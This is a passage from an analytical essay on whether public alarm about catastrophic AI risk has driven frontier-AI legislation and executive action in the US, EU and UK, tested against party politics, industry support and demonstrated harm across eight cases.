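So the companies do not use alarm only to avoid legislation. The AI Now Institute also makes the broader claim that talk of all-powerful AI raises the standing of the people who build it. That could still be true, because a company can benefit from the attention while accepting a light legal duty.

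### Party, China and industrial policy

A third group of arguments gives alarm hardly any role. On this view, a government's AI policy depends on which party holds power, how much the government fears China and how much it wants investment. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a "total reversal" in the federal government's attitude to regulation, with early signs under Biden. The institute's *Too Big to Fail* traces public support for the industry to the belief that adopting AI is a national priority.

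In the United States, Democratic governors signed all three frontier laws, while a Republican president revoked Biden's order and the White House opposed a frontier bill in Republican Utah, even though a Republican had written it. This partisan division may be older than the alarm. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of state legislatures, looks for the beginnings of partisan conflict over AI in 2019 to 2022, when states considered more than 150 bills.

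Catastrophe is also a minor concern for many people who oppose the industry. In April 2026 Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* described fear of catastrophe as a "very junior partner" in a coalition that cares more about jobs, energy bills and the environment. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had just proposed halting data centre construction. Sanders spoke at length about extinction at the announcement, but Ocasio-Cortez did not. The AI Now Institute advises campaigners to focus on prices, wages and data centres because existential risk seems remote from people's lives.

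But party explains less than it seems to. Democratic governors in California and New York blocked the bans on releasing dangerous models. In Britain, a Conservative prime minister who did not want to regulate created the testing institute, while Labour promised a law and failed to introduce one.

A fairer test compares one government before and after an alarm, since its party, rivals and economic aims stay roughly the same. Two episodes allow this. In March 2026 the Trump White House wanted a "minimally burdensome" standard and had no formal process for examining new models; by June it had ordered one. Rishi Sunak's government planned no new body for frontier models in its March 2023 white paper, but it had one by the end of the year. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of British policy, also concludes that the sense of threat changed the government's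 approach.

In both cases the government gained a way to test models but placed no binding duty on developers in general. Rivalry with China limited what Trump would sign, and hopes for investment probably influenced Sunak. These pressures seem to have limited the effect of alarm on each government without making it irrelevant.

### Demonstrated and predicted harm

Birkland's work on disasters suggests that a danger people have seen should move lawmakers more than one that experts predict. *On Using Crises to Shift Political Will for AI*, an online essay, uses thalidomide to explain why. The drug caused severe birth defects, and predicted dangers have no such victims. The scandal touched everyone, and the strict drug rules that followed have lasted because people rarely notice the medicines those rules keep from them.

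Demonstrations have made governments move faster. Trump signed his order within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and British ministers amended their cyber bill within months of the July breakouts. But neither measure itself places a duty on developers.

The EU AI Act fits this pattern worst. Its rules for models are the strongest in the table, but negotiators agreed on them in December 2023, when the evidence for catastrophic risk was mostly prediction. Having a bill to amend seems to have mattered more than the quality of the evidence. Simon MacDougall of the software company ZoomInfo made a related point at a Dublin conference, comparing the Titanic with the Snowden leaks on mass surveillance. "It's not always the biggest event" that leads to rules, he said, according to IAPP's *AI risks are here* (2026).

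In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht doubted that demonstrations would help much. He expected near-misses to change little, because few make national headlines, and he expected an AI-assisted cyberattack to lead to better cybersecurity instead of rules for AI models. He was too pessimistic about near-misses, since the July hacks injured nobody and still led to new bills in Congress, an EU inquiry and a lawsuit by California. Trump's order covers only models' hacking ability, and Britain put its clause in a bill about protecting essential services, so his prediction about cyberattacks was close.

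### Fast orders and slow statutes

Presidents and ministers can act in weeks, while legislatures take years, but executive measures are less permanent, as Biden's order showed. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, measured how long governments took to respond after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Government | Response | Days after ChatGPT |
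| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | Acted against ChatGPT under EU privacy law | About 120 |
| China | Enacted rules for generative AI | 258 |
| United States | Biden's executive order | 334 |
| EU | Political agreement on the AI Act | 373 |

According to *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, existing legal powers determined how quickly governments responded. Italy was quickest because its privacy regulator needed no new law to block the chatbot, which it did for about a month. The same explanation works for June 2026, when the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic three days after the company released two new models. The EU's figure makes its response look slightly faster than it was, because lawmakers had been working on the Act since 2021.

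Britain fits the contrast between speed and permanence least well. Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute without a statute, and it has outlasted his government, just as its American counterpart has outlasted Biden's order. In 2024 Leicht recommended that campaigners focus on such institutes, because they attract little opposition and build up expertise for later laws. He was right that they last, but neither institute can make a company do anything.

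Statutes can also be less durable than they look. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, and Colorado has replaced its AI Act.

### United and divided industry

Laws on frontier models seem to pass more easily when some of the leading developers support them. Almost the whole industry opposed SB 1047, with Anthropic only mildly in favour, and Newsom vetoed it. He signed SB 53, which Anthropic supported. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Illinois audit bill, and no member of the state's House voted against it.

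The September 2026 call for a slowdown fits this pattern worst. The heads of most leading developers backed it, the closest the industry had ever come to agreement. Congress still passed nothing, although Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow.

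The September case also complicates Kingdon's idea that attention has the most effect when a proposal is already waiting. A waiting bill helped in Brussels and London, but in Washington no bill had a majority and the president opposed regulation. The companies also did not all want the same law. Most asked for help with coordination, while Nvidia and Meta played down the risks.

In Europe, Mistral and Aleph Alpha came closer than any other opponents to stopping the rules for AI models. They were tiny beside Google and Microsoft, but the French and German governments listened to them. Counting the companies that support a bill is therefore of little use without knowing which politicians listen to them.

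### Strict drafts and narrower laws

Several of the laws began as much stricter proposals. New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models before the RAISE Act took effect, the EU replaced Parliament's proposed rules for all foundation models with a two-tier system, and California passed a law only with its second bill.

Laura Caroli's *Toward a Federal Framework*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine texts on frontier AI: six state bills, the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine set out steps for developers to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce a model's risks. The strictest bills failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law. None of the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois or Michigan requires a "kill switch"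 to shut a model down, which was one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047.

Caroli's analysis ends in June 2026. Two bills in Congress have since revived the idea of a shutdown power. The Lieu–Moran bill includes one, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend work on a model. Neither has passed, so her finding about enacted law still holds.

Narrower bills may succeed because a strict first bill makes the next one look moderate, in which case the campaigners gained something from SB 1047 even though they lost. Or legislators may enact whatever the companies already do. SB 53 is consistent with both explanations, since the same senator wrote it after SB 1047 failed, and its findings cite the companies' own frameworks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by experts Newsom appointed between the two bills, took no side on any bill, but its case for transparency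 also gave legislators a reason, independent of the campaigners, to pass a narrower law.

The campaign to override state laws fits the pattern least well, because its proposals became stricter over time. They went from a bare moratorium in 2025 to bills with audits and a power to stop a model, and Lori Trahan's latest outline would let states keep tougher rules. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the campaign to end the same way as the other cases, since any bill has to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. He would welcome a light law, but his argument about the veto does not depend on that preference.

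### Inferring cause from eight cases

Each of the four patterns has at least one clear exception. There are only eight cases, so reclassifying one or two can create or remove a pattern, and some of the classifications are judgement calls. For example, a reader who saw Musk's support and Anthropic's cautious letter as signs of a divided industry would move SB 1047 to the other column.

The cases also influenced one another, so they provide less evidence than eight independent cases would. SB 1047 took its compute threshold from Biden's order, SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, and New York and Illinois copied much of SB 53. A chance difference in one decision might therefore have changed several rows of the table.

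The table covers episodes chosen because they are well known. It leaves out China's rules, Italy's action against ChatGPT and, more importantly, most of the alarms that led to no government rules. In 2019, for example, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse, and the episode led to self-regulation but no known government rule. Leaving out such cases probably makes alarm look more powerful than it is.

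Alarm is also hard to separate from ordinary attention. The LessWrong analysis combined a decade of news coverage and search data with a hand-made list of government actions on AI, which rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT to one a month afterwards. But news coverage was unusually positive then, and the statistical tests could not establish whether public attention led to regulation or everything was rising together. Governments may have responded to AI's importance as much as to its dangers. *Is technology governance changing*, a statistical study of how AI reached the American policy agenda, also found that the public had no special role in drawing policymakers' attention to AI's social and ethical effects.

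*Looking through a policy window* coded 63 federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020 for the problems, solutions and focusing events they mentioned. Someone could code successive drafts of each bill the same way and check whether new ideas appeared just after a warning. That would show where an idea came from, but not whether the law would have passed without it.

A true comparison would need a place that got ChatGPT without any of the warnings, and none exists. Both ChatGPT and the letters reached every government in the table within weeks. The American states are the nearest substitute, and they all heard the same warnings. Bills on frontier models in Michigan and Massachusetts had not become law by June 2026, while three other states had passed theirs. But those three all have Democratic governors, and the first to pass its bill is home to most of the frontier AI companies.
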